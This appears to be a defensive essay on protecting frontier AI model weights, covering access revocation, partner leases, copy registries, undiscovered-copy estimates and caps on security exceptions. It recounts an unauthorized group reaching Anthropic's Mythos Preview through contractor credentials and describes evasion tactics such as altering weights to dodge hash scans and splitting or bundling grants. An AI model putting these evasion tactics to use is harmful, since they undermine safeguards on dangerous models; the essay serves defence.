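Even if a partner has no copy of the weights, strangers may be able to use the model through access that the partner no longer needs or handles carelessly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited access to about 40 companies so they could improve their security. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

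According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor.

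The group had access to the model but not to its weights. It sent requests and received answers, and the reports do not describe anyone copying the weight file. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. The incident is not direct evidence of this, and a foreign government that used the model through a contractor's account would still not have the weights.

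The difference matters because Anthropic could end the group's access by closing an account. But it first had to find the account, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so unchecked mediated access can also last for weeks. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading developers' security at about RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop dishonest insiders. A contractor's employee is also an insider in practice, but one the contractor hires and supervises.

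If the reports are accurate, the account could open a model whose location the group had guessed, which suggests its permissions were broader than the contractor's task required. If an evaluator's grant names exact model versions, as a grant for raw access names exact files, guessing another version's location won't give access to it. Each evaluator also needs a personal credential tied to a particular device, which would have made it harder for one forum member to share access with the others.

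### Models on a partner's site

Some customers will not send their data to the developer's machines, or want a model inside their own country. In a security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme to help governments build AI infrastructure, OpenAI promises hardware-backed protection and strong encryption. It says that nobody will gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risk before each deployment of a new model. It also accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain sites.

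Approving each person and each model is a sensible way to control how an arrangement starts, but the statement does not cover how one ends. It does not specify who would hold the decryption keys, what would happen to the weights if a partnership broke down, or how OpenAI would check that a site had removed a model. OpenAI may address these questions in its contracts, which are private.

### Terms that give an end date some force

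Suppose a government laboratory wants to run a 2 TB model on its own site until noon on 30 June. The developer encrypts the laboratory's copy with a key it uses for nothing else, as it would for its own temporary copies, and keeps the key.

**Keys for verified machines.** Some processors and AI chips can encrypt their working memory so that the machine's administrator cannot read it. They can also sign a report of the software they have started. In a process called remote attestation, the developer's key service checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, the service sends the key in a form that only that chip can decrypt. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of protected hardware wherever evaluators have access to weights, and they make the developer responsible for providing it.

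A successful check is good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. The software must also have a narrow interface, or the laboratory's staff could use it to export the weights. The laboratory also has physical access to the chips. Researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of protected chips by tampering with the hardware, and a government laboratory may have the skills and time to do the same.

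**Leases.** Without a lease, a key that the developer sends once could work for years. With one, the software has to obtain a renewal at intervals, and if none arrives it erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory. If leases last 72 hours and the machines renew them daily, the laboratory can lose its connection for two days without an interruption. In the last three days, the developer issues shorter leases that all end at noon on 30 June. If the developer has to stop early, for example after a break-in at the laboratory, the model could keep running for up to 72 hours after the last renewal.

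If a classified site has no outside connection, a courier could bring a signed lease renewal once a month, but the developer might then have to wait up to a month to stop the model. The software also needs a trustworthy source of time, because an administrator could otherwise set the machine's clock back and keep using an expired lease.

When a lease runs out, the approved software can no longer use that encrypted copy, but the developer does not know whether someone copied the decrypted weights while the lease was valid.

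**Watermarks.** The developer can make tiny changes to the weights, different for each partner, and keep a record of them. If a copy then appears online, the developer can compare it with the record and identify the partner it came from. A mark in the weights is harder to remove than an identifier in an accompanying file, like the one reported in the LLaMA download, which anyone who notices it can delete. (The output watermarking that Hurel and colleagues list is a different technique. It marks the model's answers, which could help to detect a rival model trained on them.)

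A watermark cannot identify the employee who leaked a copy, or show whether the partner leaked it deliberately or had it stolen. Mensch said that Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, but he did not say whether it had led the company to the customer. Two partners can compare their copies to find where the weights differ, then average them to blur the marks. Further training may also weaken the marks. The main limitation is that the developer needs the leaked file to test it, and a foreign intelligence service that steals a partner's copy will not publish it. Watermarks mainly deter partners' staff, and only if the developer tells the staff about them.

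**Deletion evidence.** If the developer kept the only key, and only verified machines ever received it, the developer's records of destroying the key are the best evidence that the partner's encrypted copies are useless. If the partner had the weights in readable form, it can supply a list of the places that held them, records of wiping the disks and a signed certificate of deletion. These show that the partner followed a procedure in the places it listed, but they can't rule out other copies, such as one that a researcher put on a server under her desk. A false certificate would give the developer a claim in court, though, which may make a partner search more carefully before signing.

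The contract should count every backup and every quantised, converted or fine-tuned version as a copy, and should cover subcontractors. Partners and evaluators can return drives when their access ends, but a classified site will probably not release drives that have held its data, so the developer may have to send someone to watch them being destroyed.

**Audit rights.** The right to visit lets the developer check that the machines on site are the ones it approved and read the logs of who used them. A visit shows the site only on that day, and a partner who knows the date can hide problems beforehand. Unannounced visits are better, but many governments would refuse them. The developer can ask for more before it delivers anything, when the partner is most willing to agree. Hurel and colleagues propose a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins. Such checks are feasible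 for five partners, but would have been impractical for LLaMA if Meta approved hundreds of researchers.

**The laboratory and the developer each need a named owner.** The laboratory's owner needs the authority to order colleagues to delete files, and the developer's owner has to check on 30 June that the model has stopped running. As with an internal grant, each owner needs a deputy, and each side should tell the other when its owner changes. The developer should record the names, along with the copy's location and end date, in its copy registry, which lists every stored copy. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for expiring credentials automatically, but make termination checklists and data destruction a joint duty. Without named owners, each organisation can easily assume that the other has completed the joint tasks.

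Many partners will reasonably object that a lease lets the developer switch off something they depend on. A hospital could lose a working system over a billing dispute, and a partner government could lose one if the developer's own government ordered the developer to stop renewing. A 90-day lease would give the partner up to three months to find a replacement, but the developer could have to wait just as long to stop the model after a break-in. That is probably acceptable for a model that the developer expects to publish or replace soon. For its most capable model, the developer can offer mediated access instead, though the partner can also lose that at any time. A partner that refuses both is asking for a copy it can keep, and the developer should judge the request as such, whatever end date the contract gives.

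## Keeping an inventory of weight copies and of the paths to them

A developer can delete only the copies it knows about. The earlier examples left several copies that might be on nobody's list, such as the converted files in the conversion bucket, a crash dump on a debugging machine, and the old version that the migration team kept for switching back. Signatories of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) commit to keeping a registry that is meant to prevent this. Its objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" (another name for weights), and it has to list every device and location that stores them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this objective.

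The Code's objective covers copies of the weights, but its registry lists only the places that hold them. A developer with forty versions in one bucket could arguably comply by listing the bucket once, without recording what is in it. The Code does not define accountability. CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive systems, defines it for cryptographic keys and equipment: a particular person safeguards an item and answers for its loss or misuse. By that standard, every copy of the weights needs a particular person responsible for it, as well as a recorded location.

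Other guidance recommends less. A RAND table of security controls for model weights recommends a central inventory only for models in production, which leaves out most copies made under an exception. It also recommends regular backups, which add copies. The configuration section of the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no inventory of copies, probably because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

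### What counts as a copy

A workable rule is to count anything stored from which someone could rebuild a working model, either alone or with other pieces within reach. For the 2 TB model, that covers at least these forms:

| Form | Example | Why staff overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A snapshot from week six of training | Training software saves them automatically and may keep hundreds |
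| Shards | 400 files of 5 GB each | They may sit on several disks, none of which holds the whole model |
| Converted or compressed version | A 500 GB four-bit version | It has a different name, size and format |
| Cache | A copy on a server's own disk that lets it restart faster | Software creates it without a request |
| Backup, disk snapshot or crash dump | Last night's backup of the test cluster | A different team runs the backups, and a dump looks like a log file |
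| Difference file | Only the changes from another model | It is small and useless without the other model |
| Fragments | One layer on each of twenty engineers' machines | Each is too small to attract attention |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines checkpoints as saved snapshots of a model's parameters at specific points in training or fine-tuning. The last few checkpoints of a training run may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

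A difference file, which stores only the changes between two models, can be as dangerous as a full copy if one of the models is public. A thief who takes the file can download the public model and apply the changes to rebuild the other one. Some developers do build on public models, as Mistral did when it started from Llama 2 to make the model that leaked.

The registry needs a minimum size for fragments, or it would fill up with single matrices. A developer could register any piece that holds at least 1 percent of a model (20 GB here) and keep a running total of smaller ones. When the pieces that one person or service account can reach add up to 10 percent of the model, staff should treat them as a full copy. RAND's 2024 report advised the same tenfold margin.

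The inventory also needs a rule for removing entries. According to the unofficial online edition of the *Code of Practice* (2025), developers must protect weights until they publish or securely delete them, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Old checkpoints can therefore come off the list as public models improve. Developers should be careful when removing them, because a model that is worse overall may still be better at something dangerous, such as hacking. If an encrypted copy is being deleted by destroying its key, it stays on the list until the key is gone.

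### What each entry records

Here is an entry for the four-bit version that the conversion job made:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | 93 |
| Model and form | Version 14, four-bit, 500 GB in 100 files |
| Parent copy | 31, the original in the weights store |
| Authorising exception | Number 12, the conversion job, ending 14 May |
| Location | A named bucket, with its cloud account and region |
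| Encryption key | The key's identifier and the team that controls it |
| File hashes | One for each file |
| Owner and deputy | Two named people |
| Readers | The conversion job's service account; the whole engineering group |
| Routes out | 10 Gbit/s to the evaluation cluster |
| Last confirmed | 2 May, by a storage scan |
| Closing evidence | Blank until someone proves the copy is gone |

The entry has to identify one fixed version. The conversion job runs on every new model, so an entry for "the four-bit version of the latest model" would soon describe different weights. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), a study of public models, avoids this by recording the exact revision of each checkpoint it used, since the main branch can change, along with a hash of every file and the date of access.

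The parent field lets staff trace copies of copies. Suppose the evaluation team copies number 93 to its own cluster, creating number 101, and a nightly backup of that copy creates number 107. Neither 101 nor 107 has its own exception. When exception 12 ends, a search by exception finds only number 93, but a search for number 93 and its descendants finds all three. The parent field also helps after a theft. If the developer learns that someone broke into the evaluation cluster, it can see at once which model was there and whether the thief got the full weights or a compressed version.

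Staff won't keep these fields up to date by hand, least of all for caches and backups, and an AI agent that makes forty test copies a night may not record them either. The conversion and backup tools should create the entries automatically, and the storage system can refuse to write model-sized files that have no copy number. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a cryptographic signature ties each derived model to its verified parent and the deployment system rejects any model without a signature. This makes the lineage hard to fake, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the files with an ordinary command and never deploying them.

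### How governments account for cryptographic keys

Governments have kept similar records for decades to protect cryptographic keys, which a thief can also copy without removing the original. In the United States, the rules for these records are part of communications security, or COMSEC. The US Navy's rules are in the Naval Communications Security Material System's *EKMS-1B Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010, with amendments up to 2015).

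Each item has a short title and an accounting number, which is a serial or register number. Another code sets the minimum accounting for the item. Holders account for the most sensitive keys individually by serial number, and for some other items only by quantity. The manual also has rules for giving identifiers to electronic keys converted from physical ones and to removable media that store electronic keys. Likewise, the four-bit version of the weights and the drive that carries weights between sites should each get a number.

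A central office keeps a record separate from the holder's list. The US Army's central office maintains a "continuous and exact record" of the Army's material, according to *Comsec Accountability*, a training text. Holders take an inventory twice a year, and the Navy's manual has an annex on reconciling the results. Auditors also visit, sometimes without warning, to check the records and count everything charged to an account, including items the holder has lent to others, as *Comsec Account Audits* explains.

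The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.21 COMSEC* (2022) requires a contractor to have an account, with a manager and an alternate who both hold security clearances, before it can receive centrally tracked cryptographic keys. Such accounts are still in use, and inspectors following a June 2026 US defence checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), ask how an organisation manages its key account and review its written procedures and inspection reports. An AI developer could similarly refuse to send a partner any weights until its registry lists the copy and names an owner and a deputy at the partner.

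Weights are in some ways harder to account for than government keys. A small number of authorities issue the keys and can number each one when issuing it, whereas any program that can read the weights can make a new copy. An agency can also replace a lost key, which limits the damage to whatever the old key protected.

Even strict accounting has failed to catch copying. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, photographed key material and sold it to the Soviet Union for about seventeen years, until his arrest in 1985. An inventory during that time could have found every key list in its place. Copying 2 TB of weights leaves traces that photographing a sheet of paper does not, so an AI developer has an advantage over the Navy.

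### Checking the registry against other evidence

The registry lists only the copies and paths that people and tools have reported. To find the others, the developer needs evidence from systems that record activity whether or not anyone followed the rules.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Storage scan | Model-sized files, including ones nobody uses | Offline drives, cloud accounts outside the scan, copies that come and go between scans |
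| Key-use log | Who decrypted files, when, and often from which store | Copies nobody has read lately, and copies under another key or none |
| Network volumes | Large transfers to machines with no entry | Copies within one machine, and drives that people carry |
| Current permissions | Every account that can read a location, approved or not | Tokens the provider does not record, like the one Microsoft's researchers published |

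**Hashes find only exact copies.** A file's hash depends on its contents, not its name, so it reveals duplicates under misleading labels. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, hashed every checkpoint it used from Pythia, a family of public models, and checked that no two from the same model's training run matched. The check failed for one widely mirrored release, in which files with different checkpoint labels contained identical weights. A separate audit traced the problem through five generations of mirror copies.

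Changing a single bit changes the hash, however. Rounding the weights to four bits, compressing them or encrypting them alters almost the whole file. Splitting the same weights into 100 files instead of 400 also gives every file a new hash. Someone can hide a copy from a hash search by changing one number per file, with no noticeable effect on the model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* gives a similar reason for not relying on file checksums to detect substituted weights. RAND's table recommends hashes for checking that nobody has altered the weights, and they work well for that purpose.

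A scan for copies should therefore look at size and structure. At eight bits per weight, for example, the 2 TB model takes up about 1 TB. A training checkpoint can be several times larger than the model, because it often stores extra numbers for each weight so that training can resume. The model may be split into hundreds of files, so the scanner should add up the size of whole folders and flag any total above perhaps 100 GB. Training data and video will cause many false alarms. Many weight files start with a list of their matrices and the dimensions of each, which a program can compare with the developer's own models. Encrypting an archive hides that list, but the scanner can still flag the archive by its size.

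A scanner that could read every file in the company would be the broadest standing path to the weights. It should have access only to file names, sizes and dates, and a reviewed job should open the flagged files to check their structure.

Storage scans also find only the copies present when they run. At 10 Gbit/s, a thief could copy the model to a spare machine, send it on and delete it within an hour, between two weekly scans. Logs can still show the decryption and the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues recommend bandwidth accounting and analysis of traffic patterns to back up the hardware limit on outgoing data, and the same records can help locate copies. If a machine with no inventory entry received 500 GB, staff should search it. If it also sent out about 500 GB, they should search the machine that received the data too.

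### Listing the readers as well as the copies

The person who approved the conversion job knew of only one reader, but the whole engineering group could open the bucket. A registry listing the bucket's location, size and owner would be accurate but would omit this wider access, which is what makes the copy dangerous.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data and alternative, less secure ways to get access among the ways to bypass a main security system. The Code puts copies and readers under separate objectives, so two teams could each keep one list properly without anyone comparing them.

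The developer has to join the lists to see which routes and permissions combine into a path past the limit. In the earlier example, the route left from March and the permission left from June would appear beside the same copy, showing that they form one such path. The developer can then calculate how long each reader would need to take each copy. Anyone in the engineering group could move copy 93 to the evaluation cluster in under seven minutes. If that cluster has an uncapped internet connection, a thief could send the copy out almost as fast.

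The list of readers should come from current permissions, not from approved requests. It should include accounts that can decrypt the files, accounts that can take on a role that reads them, and administrators who can grant themselves access. Making the list is worthwhile because many buckets will have more readers than they should.

### Estimating how many copies nobody has found

Suppose scan A searches storage for model-sized files and finds 40 copies, and scan B checks three months of key-use logs and finds 35. If 28 copies appear in both, the two scans have found 47 different copies (40 + 35 − 28).

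The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many copies both scans missed. Scan B found 28 of the 40 copies on scan A's list, or 70 percent. If it also found 70 percent of all copies, then its 35 are 70 percent of the total, and the total is 50:

estimated total = A × B / both = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

About three copies are therefore still unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 47 to about 54.

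The method assumes that a copy missed by one scan is no more likely than other copies to be missed by the second. This is often false, since an old copy in a forgotten account is hard for any scan to find. Suppose there are 60 copies, and each scan has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 20 percent chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. Each scan will then find about 33 copies, with 25 or 26 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 43.

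The estimate falls further below the true total when neither scan can reach some of the copies. If another 20 copies were on unplugged drives and in cloud accounts that nobody remembers, the scans would still find 40 and 35 copies, with 28 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 when the true total was 70. Failing to recognise shared copies when comparing the lists has the opposite effect. If staff missed four of them, the overlap would fall to 24 and the estimate would rise to 58. Copies made or deleted between the scans can also distort the result.

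The formula doesn't show where the missing copies are, so the copies that only one scan found are probably more useful than the estimate. Scan A found 12 copies that scan B missed. If most of them are idle backups, which nobody decrypts, scan B needs to cover a longer period of logs. Scan B found seven that scan A missed. If all seven are in one cloud region, scan A may never have searched there.

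Staff should then compare the 47 copies with the registry. If the registry has 44 entries and 41 of them match copies that the scans found, six copies have no entry. Simply adding entries for those six would make unapproved copies look approved. Before adding an entry, someone should find out who made the copy and why, and either delete it or get a proper exception for it.

Three entries match no copy in either scan. Staff check each location and find that someone deleted one copy without recording it, and that the other two are on drives in the sealed room. No scan could have found those drives, so the estimate of 50 doesn't include them. Staff could also look for unregistered drives in places such as drawers, where anyone could have put one.

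### The registry as a map for thieves

Security staff may object that a complete registry would save an intruder weeks of searching by showing where every copy is, who can read it and which one is easiest to steal. The objection is serious, and although the Code requires the registry to be secure, it does not specify how to address this risk.

However, an intruder can often find the copies without the registry, and defenders who don't keep one may know less about their own copies than the intruder does. An intruder with a broadly privileged account can list the company's storage and sort it by size, as the defenders' scanner does. Tickets and chat messages also reveal locations, and the intruder at Cloudflare was reading internal tickets within days.

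The developer can still make the registry much less useful to a thief. It should contain no passwords, keys or access links. Its interface should show most staff only the entries for copies they own, and a tool checking whether copy 93 is still approved should get only a yes or no. Exporting the full list should require two people and alert the security team. The calculated theft times show which copies are quickest to steal, so they belong in a separate file that only a few people can open. For models under the strictest protection, the registry can stay inside the isolated network.

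An intruder or dishonest employee might also change the registry, for example by closing the entry for a copy that still exists. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) describes a defence from web security. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites. Engineers later created public logs that hold every issued certificate and allow additions but no deletions. A weights registry should not be public, but it can also allow only additions, so that a false change leaves the original entry visible. A team that cannot approve exceptions should keep the registry.

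An inventory is also less useful to a thief when it lists few copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that outsiders could check on them. A thief would gain very little from learning that the only copies were in three well-guarded buildings. A list of 50 copies, some on test clusters, would help a thief a great deal, but the developer needs that list to delete most of them.

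## Setting an exception budget

An exception budget is a cap, set in advance, on how many exceptions or how much exposure may be open at once. Without one, approvers may judge whether each request is justified without anyone considering the total. If the registry lists fifty copies, the weights may still be easy to steal even though every copy has an owner, an end date and two approvers.

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an exception budget for its model weights, so the proposal has no public track record. The case for it rests on arithmetic and an analogy with how software companies ration outages.

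### How sound approvals add up

Say a developer approves six grants a week. Staff close 90 percent of them, after two weeks on average, and forget the other 10 percent. The number open follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average number open = new grants per week × average weeks each stays open

Each week, 5.4 grants are opened that staff will close after two weeks, so about 11 of these are open at any time. Another 0.6 a week are forgotten and stay open indefinitely. After two years, 62 forgotten grants bring the total to 73 open grants, and the total rises by another 31 every year.

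*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) works through a similar mix in a maternity ward. Five mothers arrive each day, 90 percent stay two days and 10 percent stay seven. The average stay is 2.5 days, so the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average, and that average stays constant over time. The developer's total keeps growing because its slow 10 percent of exceptions are never closed.

That example assumes a steady state, which does not hold while open grants are accumulating. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves that the law also holds exactly over any limited period, provided one counts only the time that falls within it. During the first two years, the developer's 624 grants were open for an average of seven weeks each, so an average of 42 were open at any time. A security team that reported this average would understate the current number, which is 73.

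All 62 forgotten grants could have come from reasonable approvals. An approver who believes that a path has a 0.5 percent chance of compromise per year accepts a risk of about 0.02 percent by opening it for two weeks, which may be acceptable for fixing a fault. If the grant is then forgotten, the 0.5 percent annual risk continues indefinitely for access that nobody uses, which the approver never agreed to. Stricter approval would reduce the number of forgotten grants only in proportion to the requests refused. If the developer turned down half, it would still have 31 forgotten grants after two years.

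Automatic expiry does much better. If every grant lapses after 14 days and owners renew 30 percent of those that come due, the average grant lasts 20 days (14 ÷ 0.7). At six new grants a week, the number open then levels off at about 17. Little points out that when the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to reduce the number of items in a system is to reduce the average time each one stays. A shorter expiry period may reduce the number less than expected, however, if owners renew more often. If the developer cut the period to seven days and the renewal rate doubled to 60 percent, the average grant would last 17.5 days, and 15 would be open instead of 17.

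Expiry doesn't limit how many requests arrive. If AI agents raised the number of approved grants from six a week to sixty, and each grant still lasted 20 days, about 171 would be open at once. A cap of 25 open grants would allow fewer than nine new grants a week, and the other fifty-one or so requests would have to wait or use a narrower interface. A developer with working expiry therefore needs the cap mainly to protect against a surge.

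The cap has to be above the average number of open grants. If requests arrive at random, an uncapped system that averages 17 open grants has 25 or more about 4 percent of the time. A cap of 17 would block new grants more than half the time. Real requests come in bursts, because one outage can prompt several, so a cap of 25 would probably be reached more than 4 percent of the time. Still, 25 is a reasonable first cap for this developer.

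### From open paths to the chance of theft

Nobody has measured how often thieves find a leftover path to model weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each open path has a 0.5 percent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is then:

1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of open paths

This comes to about 31 percent with 73 paths and about 8 percent with 17. If the true figure per path were ten times smaller, the results would be about 3.6 percent and 0.8 percent. The roughly four-to-one ratio is more reliable than either level. Even 8 percent a year is a lot for a file that nobody can recover, so a developer shouldn't treat 17 as safe and should lower the cap as it builds tools that replace raw access.

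The assumption of independence leaves out several factors, which do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. For example, many paths may depend on one login system. If a break-in there were the only danger, and its yearly chance were 0.5 percent, the yearly chance of losing the weights would be 0.5 percent with either 73 paths or 17. Closing 56 paths would then achieve nothing, and the developer would do better to spend the effort on securing the login system.

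The 31 percent is also too low because nobody is watching the forgotten paths, whereas the owner of a path in daily use may notice something odd. If each of the 62 forgotten paths carried a 1 percent risk and each of the 11 active ones 0.25 percent, the total risk would be about 48 percent. With 17 active paths at 0.25 percent each and no forgotten ones, it would be about 4 percent.

Thieves look for the weakest path, so the worst path matters more than the average one. Leftover exceptions from different projects can also combine into one path. There are 1,891 possible pairs among 62 leftover exceptions, compared with 136 among 17. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody will check all 1,891 by hand.

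### What to count

The simplest budget counts open grants. The registry already records this number, and staff can understand it without training. However, this method counts a five-day read of one layer the same as a two-year copy on an outside cluster.

A second option is to count the people with raw access. The nearest official counterpart to an exception budget is in the EU's *Code of Practice*, which commits signatories to "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters". In context, a hardened interface is one that the security team has reviewed and that has protections such as an output limit. An engineer with a raw copy on a test cluster has non-hardened access.

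The Code gives no figure, so a developer could satisfy its wording by limiting access to 500 people. Counting people also misses service accounts and AI agents. The Code's six-monthly access audits do cover software, but the same developer would open about 156 grants between audits.

Published commitments from developers are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that would limit access to "a small number of experts" for the most dangerous models and to "a core research team" for the level below. The paper gives the framework 10 percent for the precision of these measures and asks how the company would keep access limited. The public version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of May 2026, includes neither a cap on exceptions nor a number of people with access. Anthropic removed parts of it, partly to avoid informing attackers,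 and shares the full text with its full-time employees and board. The company may therefore have an internal cap. But a number such as 25 would help a thief very little, so secrecy is a weak reason not to publish one.

The third option is to measure exposure, by multiplying the size of the copy, the time it is open and the width of the path out. Width multiplied by time gives the most data that could leave, which is the limit that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* relies on. Here are four grants for the 2 TB model:

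| Grant | Share of a working model | Days open | Width (Gbit/s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, behind a 100 kB/s limit | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0008 | 0.00004 |
| Full copy, behind the same limit | 1 | 14 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| Full copy on an outside test cluster | 1 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Forgotten four-bit copy on that cluster | 1 | 730 | 10 | 7,300 |

Counting grants would weight every row equally, even though the last row accounts for 98 percent of the exposure when it is calculated as the product. "Size" has to mean the share of a working model, not the number of bytes. The four-bit copy in the last row takes up 500 GB, so measuring bytes would give it a quarter of the original's score, although it is easier to steal.

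Even a single path adds exposure for as long as it stays open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, but took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but by then the path had been open for several weeks. A budget that covered only approved grants would have missed this exposure.

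The product also has faults. A 1 Gbit/s path scores a tenth as high as a 10 Gbit/s path, but someone could still copy the whole 2 TB model over the slower path overnight, in about four and a half hours. A sealed room has a width of zero, so its product is zero even if it holds a full copy that somebody could carry out on a drive. Few engineers could also guess what a score of 140 means.

A simpler version keeps most of the benefit. A path counts as wide if a working copy could leave over it before the security team would notice. If the team needs a week to notice and a compressed copy is 200 GB, any path faster than about 330 kB per second is wide. The developer can then cap the number of wide paths open at once, perhaps at three, within the overall cap of 25 grants. Separate caps also fit Little's law, which applies to each class of grant as well as to the total. One long partner grant a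 week can take up more of the overall cap than four short debugging grants a week, and only a breakdown by class will show this.

### What happens when the budget runs out

Software companies already run budgets of this kind for outages. People who build a service want to release new features quickly, and the engineers who keep it running want fewer changes, because changes cause most failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the two sides agree in advance on a reliability target. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If 99.9 percent of requests must succeed and the service receives a million in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. Releases continue as long as some of the budget remains.

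An automatic monitoring system measures the errors, so neither side can argue about the count. Google found that product teams became more careful on their own as the budget shrank, because they did not want to lose their next launch. For this to work, Google adds, the reliability engineers must have the authority to stop launches.

Under Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a team that overspends its error budget halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget requires a written review, and disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Thurgood says the policy isn't meant as a punishment. Thomson and Laing (2019), in *Extending the Error Budget Model to Security and Feature Freshness*, proposed using the same model for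 security.

A developer could copy much of this. The security team and the research and serving teams would agree on the cap of 25 together, and the registry, checked against storage scans, would do the counting. Google Cloud describes a policy that begins with automatic alerts, then calls in the developers, and blocks releases only when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. For exceptions, the steps might be:

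- At 20 open grants, the owners of the oldest ones get a message asking whether they can close them.
- At 23, the security team goes through the list with the team leads.
- At 25, nobody gets a new grant until another one closes. Access needed to repair a security flaw or delete a copy is exempt.

The first time this happens, the cap should cause little disruption. A developer with no automatic expiry and 73 open grants has 62 that nobody needs, and staff can make room by closing those. Once expiry works, every open grant has a user who wants it, and each refusal is disruptive.

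Refusing a grant would sometimes be unreasonable. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override a freeze. They want it to be burdensome to use, and they want the company to treat each use as a failure and write a review of how it came about. An AI developer might allow two overrides a quarter, each for 72 hours, with the chief information security officer's approval. Each override should allow one grant above the cap, and that grant should still need its two approvers.

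Hilton and colleagues also warn that changes build up during a freeze. After Google stops releases for an event such as Black Friday, it expects an unusually bad week when all the waiting changes go out together. Two weeks at the cap would leave the AI developer with about twelve waiting requests. If approvers receive all twelve on one morning, they will review them badly. It is better to admit the requests one at a time as places come free, and to ask each requester again whether they still need access, since some engineers will have solved the problem another way.

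An error budget works better over a rolling period than a calendar month, because with a monthly reset a team that exceeds its budget on the 28th waits only a few days, while one that exceeds it on the 1st waits almost the whole month. An exception budget can avoid resets by capping the number of exceptions open at once. This improves on an error budget, which recovers as bad days drop out of the period, because the cap frees up room only when somebody closes a grant.

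The analogy is weaker in two other respects. Users notice an outage, and the company can count the failed requests, but an open path that no thief has found causes no visible loss. Teams will therefore notice the inconvenience of the cap but never its benefit. Hilton and colleagues also compare an error budget to household money, which is there to be spent. Treating an exception budget that way would be harmful, because each place left unfilled under the cap means one less path for copying the weights.

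### How people get round a cap

**Bundling.** People adapt their requests to whatever the budget counts. If it counts grants, five teams can combine their requests into one. Suppose each team needs a different set of files. Five separate grants give each team only its own set, for five combinations of team and files. One bundled grant gives every team all five sets, for twenty-five combinations. The count falls by four while exposure grows fivefold. Signs of bundling are a falling number of grants with more readers and files in each, and stated purposes that join unrelated jobs with "and".

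Engineers can also get around a limit by splitting a request into smaller ones. If the developer caps only full copies, an engineer can make partial reads that add up to a full copy. If the developer limits the length of each grant, an engineer can file two 14-day grants back to back under different titles. Reviewers should look for runs of small grants with the same owner or destination, especially if many fall just below a threshold. Counting both grants and people with access makes it harder to get around the budget, because splitting raises the first count and bundling raises the second.

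A cap on exceptions gives people a new reason to hide them instead of asking for approval, and many organisations have informal exceptions even without a cap. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of 200 American security leaders whose organisations had granted security or compliance exceptions in the past year. Of these leaders, 36 percent described the exceptions as informal workarounds. The survey was commissioned by Replica Cyber, which sells a secure platform for running applications, and covered exceptions of every kind. It is fair evidence that informal exceptions are common, but it doesn't measure their rate at AI developers.

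Engineers can also hide an exception by running a new job under somebody else's grant or by relabelling raw access as "production infrastructure" that the policy does not cover. The clearest warning is a sudden drop in requests when the cap starts to limit new grants, if nobody has built a tool that would explain the drop. If engineers are hiding exceptions, scans will probably find more copies without registry entries, and the key-use log will include accounts that no grant names. A total that stays at 24 for months is also worth investigating.

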